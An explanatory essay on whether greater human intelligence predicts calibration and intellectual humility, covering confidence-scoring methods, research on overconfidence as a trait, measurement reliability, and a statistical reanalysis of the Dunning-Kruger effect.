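# Does greater human intelligence predict intellectual humility and calibration?

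## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In psychology, intelligence is what performance on a wide range of mental tests has in common, usually reported as an IQ. Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and that one's knowledge is limited. Psychologists have tested versions of the claim that more intelligent people are better calibrated and more intellectually humble for decades, with conflicting results.

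Greater intelligence might predict humility and calibration because judging whether an answer is right draws on many of the same skills as producing it. Someone who can follow a proof can usually also find errors in one, including her own. The psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger based a famous theory on this overlap in 1999, as the University of Michigan's *Why we think we know more than we do* recounts. If they were right about the overlap, people who reason better should catch more of their own mistakes and doubt themselves when they are likely to be wrong.

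The case against is that a person who reasons well can also build better defences for what she already believes. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, hold that the function of reasoning is to persuade, and that skilled arguers look for support for their views rather than for the truth. There is some evidence for this case too. Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*, had students write down their thoughts on social and political issues and scored the arguments on each side. Earlier work in the same programme had found that the quality of people's arguments rose with IQ, yet in the later experiments the more intelligent students were somewhat more biased. Both results can hold, because a student who writes six points for her own side and one against it has argued more fully, but also more lopsidedly, than a classmate who writes two for and one against.

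### Four things that pass for humility

Part of the trouble is that "knowing what one does not know" can mean at least four things.

The first term is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she forecast an 80% chance of rain.

Discrimination, which some researchers call resolution, is how well people's confidence separates the answers they got right from those they got wrong. A student who leaves an exam and correctly names the three questions he missed has excellent discrimination. It is easy to confuse with calibration. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten quiz questions and get six right. Ana says she is 60% sure of every answer, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify which six are right. Ben says he is 95% sure of each of his six right answers and 85% sure of each of his four wrong ones. His discrimination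 is perfect, but he is poorly calibrated because his confidence averages 91% and he was right only 60% of the time. Formulas that score confidence against accuracy can measure calibration and discrimination separately.

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) defines myside bias as evaluating evidence, generating evidence and testing hypotheses in a way biased toward one's own prior opinions. For example, a homeowner who opposes a new block of flats might read two traffic surveys, each covering too few days, and notice the flaw only in the one that favours the flats. He might still be well calibrated about geography or football scores.

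The last term is self-reported intellectual humility. A questionnaire may ask people how far they accept that their beliefs could be wrong. Someone who often says "I may be mistaken" can score high even if he has not changed an opinion in years. The entry on intellectual humility in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts over a dozen measures, and self-reports are by far the most common. The evidence it cites on them is mixed. Several studies link high scores to less overclaiming of knowledge, but Costello and colleagues reported in 2023 that the questionnaires do not predict metacognitive skill, the ability to judge one's own thinking.

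Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for treating different things as the same because they share a label. The claim that smarter people are humbler risks this fallacy, because it could hold for calibration but not for myside bias. A study of one is weak evidence about the other.

### What intelligence tests measure

More than a century ago, Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests share the general factor, or g. IQ scores put test performance on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

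Within that general factor, psychologists distinguish two parts. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems. A standard measure is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and vocabulary. The two could plausibly affect humility and calibration differently. Knowing more helps people answer quiz questions correctly and perhaps recognize what they don't know, whereas finding a flaw in an unfamiliar argument seems to depend more on fluid intelligence. Researchers often use whatever test is quick, so it helps to check which one a study used. Perkins gave his students the Quick Word Test, which relies heavily on vocabulary. Many American studies use college admission scores, which correlate highly with IQ.

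Ordinary IQ tests don't measure how sure people are of their answers or whether they can state the other side's case. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) point out that overconfidence and myside bias are among the things these tests leave out, even though psychologists and the public take a high score as a mark of good thinking. IQ scores might still predict these things, but finding out requires measuring them separately and comparing the results with people's IQ scores.

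### What people can do and what they tend to do

Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* reports that most people can reason through both cases when they know they have to, for instance when "cannot be determined" is not an option. Few do so unprompted, and the tendency to do so is only weakly correlated with intelligence.

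The question requires a distinction between an ability, which is what someone can do when told to, and a thinking disposition, which is what the same person tends to do unprompted. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) include working memory and perceptual speed among the abilities. Their dispositions include collecting information before making up one's mind and matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence. Intelligence tests measure ability almost by design, since their instructions are meant to remove ambiguity and their items do not include a tempting wrong answer. In daily life, people often face tempting wrong answers and seldom get instructions.

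In Perkins's experiments, students habitually neglected the side they disagreed with. When an experimenter pressed them to develop their arguments further, without giving hints about the issue, they went far beyond what they had produced alone, so they had not been working near the limits of their ability. This weakens the simple argument that clever people know their limits, because that argument depends on people who can check their own reasoning actually doing so. Keith Stanovich uses the word "dysrationalia" for an extreme form of this gap between what people can do and what they do, in which someone fails to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence.

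### How to read a correlation

Nearly all the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two scores have no linear relation. Sportscience's *A New View of Statistics* gives the most useful reading of r, as the slope of the line that predicts one score from another when both have the same spread. Suppose a calibration test were scored on the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the best guess of the calibration score of someone with an IQ of 130, and how widely the scores of people with that IQ would scatter around it.

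| r | Best guess for a person with IQ 130 | Standard deviation around that guess | Chance that a person above average on one test is above average on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 103 | 14.9 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 109 | 14.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 115 | 13.0 | 67% |

The last column uses a method from *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019), which is meant for readers who find r hard to interpret. In the paper's example, the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of 0.4, so a father of above-average height has a 63% chance of having a son of above-average height, compared with 50% if the heights were unrelated. The percentages in the column also give the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IQ is the better calibrated.

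So even r = 0.5 is of little use for predicting how any one person will score, and r = 0.1 is of almost none. Such correlations can still matter. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, give some familiar comparisons, such as about 0.11 for antihistamines and relief from a runny nose, and 0.44 for height and weight among American adults. The average published effect in social psychology is 0.21, which is probably an overestimate because journals favour striking results. They consider 0.3 large, and think a reported 0.4 or more in psychological research is likely to be a gross overestimate. They add that small effects can accumulate. Someone who is slightly better at judging their own certainty, and does so several times a day for years, could benefit a good deal.

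A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* notes that among professional basketball players, height has a trivial and sometimes even negative correlation with performance. Height still helps in basketball, but short players never became professionals, and the differences in height among the tall players who did predict little about how well they play.

University samples suffer from a milder form of this, which statisticians call restriction of range. The reason is no longer that students are unusually bright. Uttl, Violo and Gibson (2024), in *Meta-analysis*, put the average IQ of North American undergraduates today at 102, and Uttl, Sikma and Surjko (2026), in *University Students' Average IQ Has Declined to the Population Average*, found averages of 101 and 103 in two large samples. But a single campus tends to admit people who resemble one another.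 One sample of Harvard students in the 2024 analysis had a standard deviation of 10.9, and an older one from San Jose State College had 8, against 15 in the population. If r is the correlation in the population and u is the sample's standard deviation divided by the population's, the sample will show roughly

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A true correlation of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.22 among those Harvard students and 0.17 at San Jose. The same correction can be reversed to estimate the population correlation from a sample. Stanovich and West report correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and a range of tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. If all those samples had a standard deviation of 10, the population correlations would be about 0.29 to 0.49. Stanovich and West maintain that even with corrected correlations, many intelligent people could still reason badly.

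No correction can establish a cause. If intelligent people turn out to be better calibrated, the reason may be their intelligence, or it may be schooling, which raises test scores and might also teach people to hedge. The influence could even run the other way, because people who habitually doubt their first answer will score higher on intelligence tests. Experiments that deliberately change one thing are more informative. Perkins's group taught high-school students a course of sixteen lessons, and the students then paid markedly more attention to the other side of an issue. The study had only 37 students, but sixteen hours of teaching is unlikely to raise general intelligence, so the habit can probably change without a change in intelligence.

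### Actively open-minded thinking

The disposition called actively open-minded thinking, or AOT, recurs throughout this literature. The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the concept in the 1980s, and *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* (Baron and Streicher, 2021) describes it as a set of standards for thinking in general. A person who meets Baron's standards searches for information as thoroughly as the question deserves, fairly considers possibilities other than the one they first favoured, and holds a level of confidence that suits the amount and quality of their thinking. Good calibration is therefore close to being part of the ideal. AOT also overlaps with intellectual humility but is not the same, because one can weigh other people's views fairly and still give little thought to one's own limits.

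Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is a disposition to seek evidence against one's view and to revise the view when the evidence requires it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where disagreement earns the higher score. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, UBC Sauder's page for Baron's 11-item version, states that the scale covers beliefs about how one should think and "is not a measure of thinking itself".

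Wording can change the results considerably. In an experiment, Stanovich and Toplak found that the word "belief" in an item affects highly religious respondents differently and inflates the negative correlation between AOT and religiosity. They conjecture that religious people take the word to mean their faith, while secular people think of something easier to give up. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between AOT and religious belief shrank from −0.42 to −0.20. Still, the scale predicts performance on most tests of rational thinking, often even when researchers control for cognitive ability. The exception is myside bias, which is odd because the scale seems designed to detect it. In *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test*, Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) tried another format, which describes a situation and asks people how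 they would respond.

A second question is whether any of this applies to AI systems. Does a model that solves harder problems also state confidence that matches its accuracy, abstain when it lacks the answer, and revise its answers for good reasons rather than under pressure? The human evidence concerns differences among people, so we need a separate argument to draw any conclusions from it about machines, which are built and trained differently.

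## How to score confidence against accuracy

Ana, Ben and a third player, Cara, take a new quiz of 100 open-ended questions, and after each answer they state the chance that it is right. Ana and Ben both say 80% every time, but Ana gets 60 right and Ben gets 80. Cara also gets 60 right, but she varies her confidence. She says 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, and she says 30% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. The questions have to be open-ended because a pure guess on a two-option question is right half the time, so nobody would have reason to say 30%.

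The quickest measure is the overconfidence score, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* defines as mean confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. Ana scores +20 points, while Ben and Cara both score 0.

A score of 0 can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If Cara had got 30 right in each half of the quiz, her mean confidence would still equal her accuracy, but she would have been overconfident by 30 percentage points on one half and underconfident by 30 on the other. A calibration curve would show both errors. To draw one, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the percentage right in each group against that confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Ana's curve is a single point, 20 percentage points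 below the diagonal, and Cara's actual results give two points, both on the diagonal.

A calibration curve needs many answers at each level of confidence. If someone has an 80% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and reports 80% confidence, luck alone will make them appear to be off by at least 20 percentage points about 23% of the time.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It began as a check on weather forecasts, and researchers now use it on AI models too. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Ana gets 0.28, the average of 0.04 for each of her 60 right answers and 0.64 for each of her 40 wrong ones. Ben gets 0.16 and Cara 0.15.

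The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the person says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the person says. It is smallest when q equals p, so she cannot expect to score better by stating more or less confidence than she has.

The same algebra splits the score for a whole quiz into three parts:

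Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the confidence people state and the proportion they get right at that level of confidence. Despite the name, lower is better. The table below calls it calibration error, because "reliability" has another meaning in psychological testing.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the proportion right at each level of confidence and the proportion right overall. Cara's is 0.09, because her accuracy is 30 points above her average on one half of the quiz and 30 points below it on the other.
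- Uncertainty is the proportion right multiplied by the proportion wrong, so it depends only on how many questions the person got right.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Overconfidence score | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
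| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gamma | undefined | undefined | 0.91 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Ana and Ben judged themselves identically. Ben is perfectly calibrated only because he knows more, and on a quiz where he got 60 right, his scores would have matched Ana's. Cara knows less than Ben but judges her own knowledge better. If all three had to discard the 50 answers they trusted least, Ana and Ben would have to choose at random, whereas Cara would keep 50 answers, 45 of them right.

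This makes it hard to tell whether intelligence improves calibration. Suppose Ben has the higher IQ. A researcher who compares IQs with overconfidence scores will conclude that the more intelligent player judges himself better, when he only answered more questions correctly.

### Measuring discrimination by itself

The last two rows of the table measure only discrimination, not calibration. Both start by pairing every right answer with every wrong one. Cara has 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. In 1,575 of them she was surer of the right answer, in 75 she was surer of the wrong one, and in 750 she was equally sure of both.

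The gamma correlation leaves out the ties. It is the difference between the first two counts divided by their sum, or (1,575 − 75) / (1,575 + 75) = 0.91 for Cara. Leaving out ties can greatly inflate the score. If Ana had said 80% on 99 questions and 30% on just one, which she got wrong, her gamma would be a perfect 1 because of her lower confidence on that one question.

The area under the type 2 ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with each tie counted as half a success. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer rather than about the question. The curve plots the share of right answers above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. An area of 0.5 means no discrimination. Cara's area is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81, while Ana, with her single doubt, would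 get only 0.51.

Neither measure would change if Cara had said 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 30%, because the order of her answers would be the same, but her Brier score would rise from 0.15 to 0.37. Readers therefore can't tell from discrimination alone whether people's stated confidence matches how often they are right, or from the overconfidence score alone whether people know which answers to doubt.

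### Three forms of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008) argue in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* that researchers have used "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, like a student who believes he got five questions right when he got three. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right. A common test of overprecision asks people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the correct answer, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies Moore and Healy cite, these ranges contain the correct answer less than half the time.

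Someone who thinks she beat her classmates may of course have beaten them, so a measure of overplacement has to subtract any real advantage:

overplacement = (own estimated score − other person's estimated score) − (own actual score − other person's actual score).

If a student thinks she beat a classmate 8 to 5 but actually won 7 to 6, her overplacement is 3 − 1 = 2.

Ana's +20 points mix two of these forms. She is too sure of her individual answers, which is overprecision, but her numbers also imply that she expects to get 80 right, which is overestimation. In about 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted, people rated their confidence in single answers, as Ana did, so researchers could not tell the two apart. Researchers can separate them by asking people how likely they think each possible total score is. This can show, for example, that someone is far too sure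 that she did badly, which combines overprecision with underestimation.

Moore and Healy did this with 82 Carnegie Mellon students, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: six easy, six medium and six hard. The students gave probabilities for their own score and for that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned money under a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. The table gives the averages after students finished a quiz but before they learned their score.

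| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The students were overprecise at every level of difficulty. On average, they were 90.5% confident in their ranges, but the ranges contained the true score only 73.1% of the time.

### The hard-easy effect

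People tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Ana and Ben show it in its simplest form. A person who always says 80% is overconfident on any quiz where she gets less than 80% right and underconfident on any quiz where she gets more. Real people adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the task, but not by enough.

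Moore and Healy explain why with a little probability theory. A person comes to a quiz with some expectation m of her score, which was 5.36 on average among their students, and finishes it with a gut feeling y about how it went. Gut feelings are fallible, so her best estimate lies between the two:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y,

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger the less reliable the gut feeling is. On an easy quiz, y is usually above m, so the estimate falls short of the true score. On a hard quiz it overshoots. In the table above, the estimates lie about 6% of the way back from the true score to 5.36 on easy quizzes, and 17% of the way back on hard ones. The difference makes sense, because people usually know whether they got an easy question right. Hardly anyone is in doubt after naming the capital of the United States.

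People know even less about how others did than about how they did themselves, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. After an easy quiz, a student underestimates everyone else more than she underestimates herself and concludes that she did better than they did, while after a hard quiz she concludes that she did worse. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement had a correlation of −0.64. This explanation doesn't require vanity, but Moore and Healy acknowledge that it does not account for overprecision.

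The choice of questions also affects measured overconfidence, so a result such as "people are overconfident by 15 points" partly reflects the quiz. Some psychologists argue that laboratory overconfidence arises partly because quiz writers pick too many tricky questions. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* notes that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers instead draw questions at random from a natural domain.

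A quiz that is hard for most people may be easy for a very able person. The hard-easy effect will then lower her overconfidence score, possibly below zero, even if she has no special insight into herself. A score below zero means she is underconfident, which is also a calibration error, but in a simple correlation with IQ it would look like further improvement. A fairer comparison matches the questions to each person's ability, so that everyone gets about the same share right. The same tendency for self-ratings to fall closer to the middle than actual scores is central to the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the worst performers overrate themselves most.

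### Whether overconfidence is a stable trait

Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, doubt that overconfidence is consistent enough to count as a trait. If a person's overconfidence changes from one task to the next, intelligence, which is fairly stable, can predict little of it.

In one study, 381 American baseball fans did three tasks of ten items each. They predicted the winners of upcoming games, worked on difficult items from Raven's matrices, and tried to guess the weights of people in photographs to within ten pounds. After each task they estimated their own score, the average score and how widely everyone's scores would spread. Ten months later, 138 of them repeated the tasks and estimates. In another study, 135 football fans predicted the results of ten games and, a week later, of ten more.

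| Average correlation | Between different tasks | Between different tasks, ten months later | Between football forecasts a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Li and colleagues measured baseball fans' overconfidence on the same tasks twice, ten months apart. The correlations between the first and second measurements on each task ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. The same fans also completed a questionnaire about actively open-minded thinking both times, and those scores had a correlation of 0.71.

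Overprecision looks like the exception, but its high correlations might partly reflect how people use the on-screen sliders. Li and colleagues measured it by comparing the spread of scores each person predicted with the actual spread, which is the same for everyone. Differences between people therefore came only from how wide a spread they drew, and most people drew it too wide, which is the opposite of overprecision.

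Two further studies support this suspicion. Li and colleagues asked 242 people to identify objects in blurred images, estimate their scores, and show in four ways how sure they were of the estimate. Participants rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, bet up to a dollar, gave a range they were 90% sure of, and assigned a probability to every possible score. The average correlation between these measures was only 0.11, so someone who reports high confidence on the scale may be unwilling to bet. The correlation was 0.46 in a simulation of people with coherent beliefs and similarly noisy answers, and 0.20 among 163 basketball fans who predicted the margin of a game that presumably mattered more to them.

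The baseball study also gives a real example of the difference between Ana and Ben. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking overestimated themselves less on Raven's matrices (r = −0.15). This was because they solved more of the puzzles, not because they gave noticeably lower estimates of their scores.

### A task on which nobody knows how they did

Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024) argue in *Individual differences in overconfidence* that the ordinary measures are flawed because they all subtract performance from confidence, and performance depends on skill, luck and the difficulty of the task. They therefore looked for a task on which people have no idea how well they are doing. Participants see ten distorted images, each for a fraction of a second, and choose which of two things each one showed, such as a chimpanzee or a baseball player. They then estimate how many they got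 right beyond what guessing would produce.

People scored an average of about 5.9 out of 10, slightly better than chance, but those with higher scores did not give higher estimates of their scores. The correlations between estimated and actual scores were −0.17 and −0.02 in samples of 302 and 499 people. Binnendyk and Pennycook conclude that the estimate alone can measure overconfidence, because subtracting the actual score only adds noise. In two further samples, people's estimates had correlations of 0.54 and 0.53 with their own estimates 15 days later. Subtracting actual scores lowered these correlations to 0.35 and 0.32. Averaging the confidence people expressed after each image raised the correlation over time to 0.77, as high as for many personality questionnaires.

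Outside the task, people who gave higher estimates tended to believe more in conspiracy theories (r = 0.34) and to be worse at telling true headlines from false ones (r = −0.28). Their self-reported intellectual humility was barely lower (r = −0.08).

It is less clear that the task measures *over*confidence. A person who estimates that she got one more right than she would have by guessing is about correct on average, and Li and colleagues insist that a measure of overconfidence must, by definition, take accuracy into account. Binnendyk and Pennycook concede that the task may also measure people's confidence in their eyesight rather than a general tendency to be confident. The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. People look overconfident on the original wording, but when Li and colleagues asked for the total number correct, people looked far too modest, with an average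 estimate of 2.4 out of 10, less than half of what pure guessing gives.

Members of both camps, including Moore and Pennycook, also worked together on *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, agreeing in advance which tests would be decisive. They gave 942 American adults several new tasks on which performance was meant to be random. People who were confident on one task tended to be confident on the others, and the team concluded that overconfidence might be a trait. Li, Hale and Moore still see a weakness in the joint study, which measured confidence in much the same way on each task. A habit of pushing sliders to the right would produce the same result.

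### Why the two camps disagree

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) make the strongest claim that overconfidence is a trait. In *Individual differences in overconfidence*, they report that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision share a "core overconfidence" that is stable over both short and long periods. They still find it when they choose tasks so that people who are good at one are not especially likely to be good at another. But they agree with the sceptics that correlations between single measures of overconfidence tend to be modest.

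How can modest correlations be evidence for a stable trait? Li and colleagues ask how well one measurement predicts another, and a correlation of 0.12 or 0.15 predicts almost nothing. Lawson and colleagues ask what many measurements have in common. If single measures have an average correlation of r with each other, the average of k such measures has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Reliability here means the correlation one would expect between two equally good measurements of the same thing. With r = 0.15, an average over three tasks has a reliability of 0.35, but an average over twenty tasks reaches 0.78. Intelligence tests work the same way, in that a score based on sixty puzzles is much more reliable than a score based on one.

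The two camps disagree about what the measures share, so both can be right about the numbers. Averaging the measures strengthens whatever they have in common, which could be overconfidence, general confidence whether justified or not, or a particular way of answering questionnaires. The evidence for a stable habit of confidence seems good for each measure taken separately, at least when the question format stays the same. The evidence that people differ consistently in how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy is weaker, though the work of Lawson and colleagues makes it hard to dismiss.

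Twin studies suggest that overconfidence has a modest stable component. Dooley, Kettlewell and Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated that genes account for about 19% of the differences in overestimation and 17% of those in overplacement. Most of the rest came from influences that twins do not share. That category normally includes measurement error, so the genetic estimates could be higher with a better measure of overconfidence.

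### What an unreliable measure costs

Even if there is a stable trait, a study that measures it badly will have trouble linking it to intelligence. The correlation that a study can expect to observe is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

Li and colleagues report reliabilities in Moore and Healy's data of 0.95 for overprecision, 0.29 for overplacement and 0.21 for overestimation. A good IQ test has a reliability of about 0.9. If the true correlation between intelligence and overestimation were 0.30, which is large by the standards of psychology, the observed correlation would be about 0.30 × √(0.21 × 0.9) = 0.13. With the same true correlation, the observed correlation would be 0.15 for overplacement and 0.28 for overprecision.

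A study can thus easily miss a true correlation of 0.30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher needs about 85 people if the correlation is 0.30 and about 460 if it is 0.13. Moore and Healy measured their students' cognitive abilities and found no significant correlation with any of the three forms of overconfidence. But with 82 students, they had only about a 20% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13. Their result is weak evidence against a link between intelligence and overestimation, but better evidence against a link with overprecision, which they measured far more reliably.

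Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. Binnendyk and Pennycook found a correlation of 0.18 between overconfidence on their image task and overconfidence on a numeracy test. The reliabilities were 0.86 and 0.52, so the corrected correlation is 0.27. Such corrections depend heavily on the estimates of reliability, which can be wrong. For two measures of overconfidence based on the same reasoning test, the observed correlation was 0.84 and one of the reliabilities was 0.40. The formula gives 1.33, which is impossible for a correlation, and Binnendyk and Pennycook reported it as 1.

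This assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a single quiz measures both ability and overconfidence, a lucky guess raises the ability score and lowers the overconfidence score at the same time. Measurement error then creates a negative correlation between the two scores instead of weakening a real one.

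## What the Dunning-Kruger effect shows once statistical error is removed

The best-known evidence that less able people judge themselves badly comes from studies with this flaw, where the same test measures both ability and overconfidence. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested Cornell University students on logical reasoning, English grammar, and the Wason selection task, in which people work out which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule. The students then estimated their percentile rank among their classmates, from 0 (the very bottom) to 99 (the very top). Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average estimate with its actual average rank.

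| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual rank | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual rank | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12th | 62nd | 86th | 68th |
| Grammar | 84 | 10th | 61st | 89th | 70th |
| Wason selection task | 140 | 13th | 53rd | 90th | 79th |

Another 65 students rated how funny jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning scored them by how well they agreed with professional comedians. The bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile but put their sense of humour at the 58th. Low scorers also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly. On the ten Wason problems, the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 on average but had solved 0.3.

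In every row of the table, the bottom quarter gave themselves lower ratings than the top quarter did. They were overconfident only in comparison with their very low scores. The table therefore doesn't support the common retelling that the ignorant are the most confident.

### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning argue that these overestimates occur because doing a task and judging the result require overlapping skills. In their view, low performers have a "dual burden" of making mistakes and being unable to see them.

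To test this, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters of the grammar group back to mark five other students' tests. The top quarter's marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After seeing their classmates' work, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had misjudged the others rather than themselves, because they assumed that what was easy for them was easy for everyone. The bottom students did not lower their estimates after seeing the same tests, which included better answers than their own.

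In an experiment within the Wason study, half the students spent about ten minutes on a training packet about testing such rules, while the rest did an unrelated task. All of them then marked each of their earlier answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately and untrained students only 3.5. The trained students also cut their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, whereas the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

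Statistical error can't easily explain this, because the training was randomly assigned and nobody's original score changed. People who learn the right method can evidently recognise mistakes they made without it. But the bottom quarter contained only 37 students, and the Wason task is a special case. A score of 0.3 out of 10 suggests that these students were consistently applying a wrong rule, which feels much the same as applying a right one. Most people who do badly on a vocabulary or grammar test, by contrast, know some answers and are unsure of others.

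Kruger and Dunning never claimed that the dual burden applies everywhere. A poor golfer can tell that she hit a bad shot because she sees where the ball went. Few people who speak no Slovenian overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, because they cannot produce an answer that looks right to them.

Their theory is also about skill at a particular task, not intelligence. It implies that a brilliant physicist who never learned grammar will overrate her grammar. When the task is an intelligence test, the theory implies that people who reason poorly can't tell that they do. But studies that use intelligence tests often ask people how intelligent they are in general, sometimes before the test begins, rather than how many puzzles they have just solved. People can answer that question from their school marks or by comparing themselves with friends, without spotting an error in a puzzle.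 So even if less intelligent people misjudge their intelligence more, the dual burden may not be the reason.

### How the pattern arises without any difference in self-insight

Imagine a large group of people who take a test and then rate themselves. Put scores and self-ratings on a scale where the average score is 0 and the standard deviation of each is 1. Let the two have a correlation of 0.3, and let everyone rate themselves 0.4 standard deviations too high. People with a given score will then rate themselves, on average, at

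self-rating = 0.3 × score + 0.4.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the mean score in the bottom quarter is 1.27 standard deviations below average. The mean self-rating in that quarter is 0.3 × (−1.27) + 0.4 = 0.02, which is near the 51st percentile. In the top quarter, the mean score is 1.27 standard deviations above average, and the mean self-rating is 0.3 × 1.27 + 0.4 = 0.78, which is near the 78th percentile.

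| Quarter, by score | Mean score | Percentile of that score | Mean self-rating | Percentile of that rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | 10th | 0.02 | 51st |
| Second | −0.32 | 37th | 0.30 | 62nd |
| Third | 0.32 | 63rd | 0.50 | 69th |
| Top | 1.27 | 90th | 0.78 | 78th |

This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result, yet everyone in the example follows the same rule, with the same optimism and the same amount of random error. Nobody has more insight than anybody else. (Kruger and Dunning averaged the students' percentile estimates directly. Doing that here would lower the top quarter's figure to about the 71st and barely change the bottom quarter's.)

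Regression to the mean accounts for most of the effect. Because self-ratings are only loosely related to scores, people with extreme scores have less extreme self-ratings. Kruger and Dunning knew this, but argued that regression alone would make people in the top quarter underestimate themselves by as much as people in the bottom quarter overestimate themselves, whereas the bottom quarter in their data was nearly four times as far off. They were right about regression alone, which in the example produces errors of 25 percentile points in each direction. Adding the shared optimism raises the bottom quarter's error to 41 points and cuts the top quarter's to 12. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller proposed this combination of regression and general optimism as an explanation in 2002.

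The same arithmetic affects any study that correlates intelligence with overestimation. In this example, self-rating minus score would correlate at −0.59 with the score. That would be a very large effect by the standards of psychology, but it would not be evidence of who knows themselves better.

Bad luck on the test is one reason for the regression. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) point out in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* that measurement error alone can make low scorers look overconfident, even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated. To remove the effect of luck, they asked economics students to estimate their exam results but sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses, which luck on the exam can't affect. The link between low skill and overconfidence became weaker but did not disappear.

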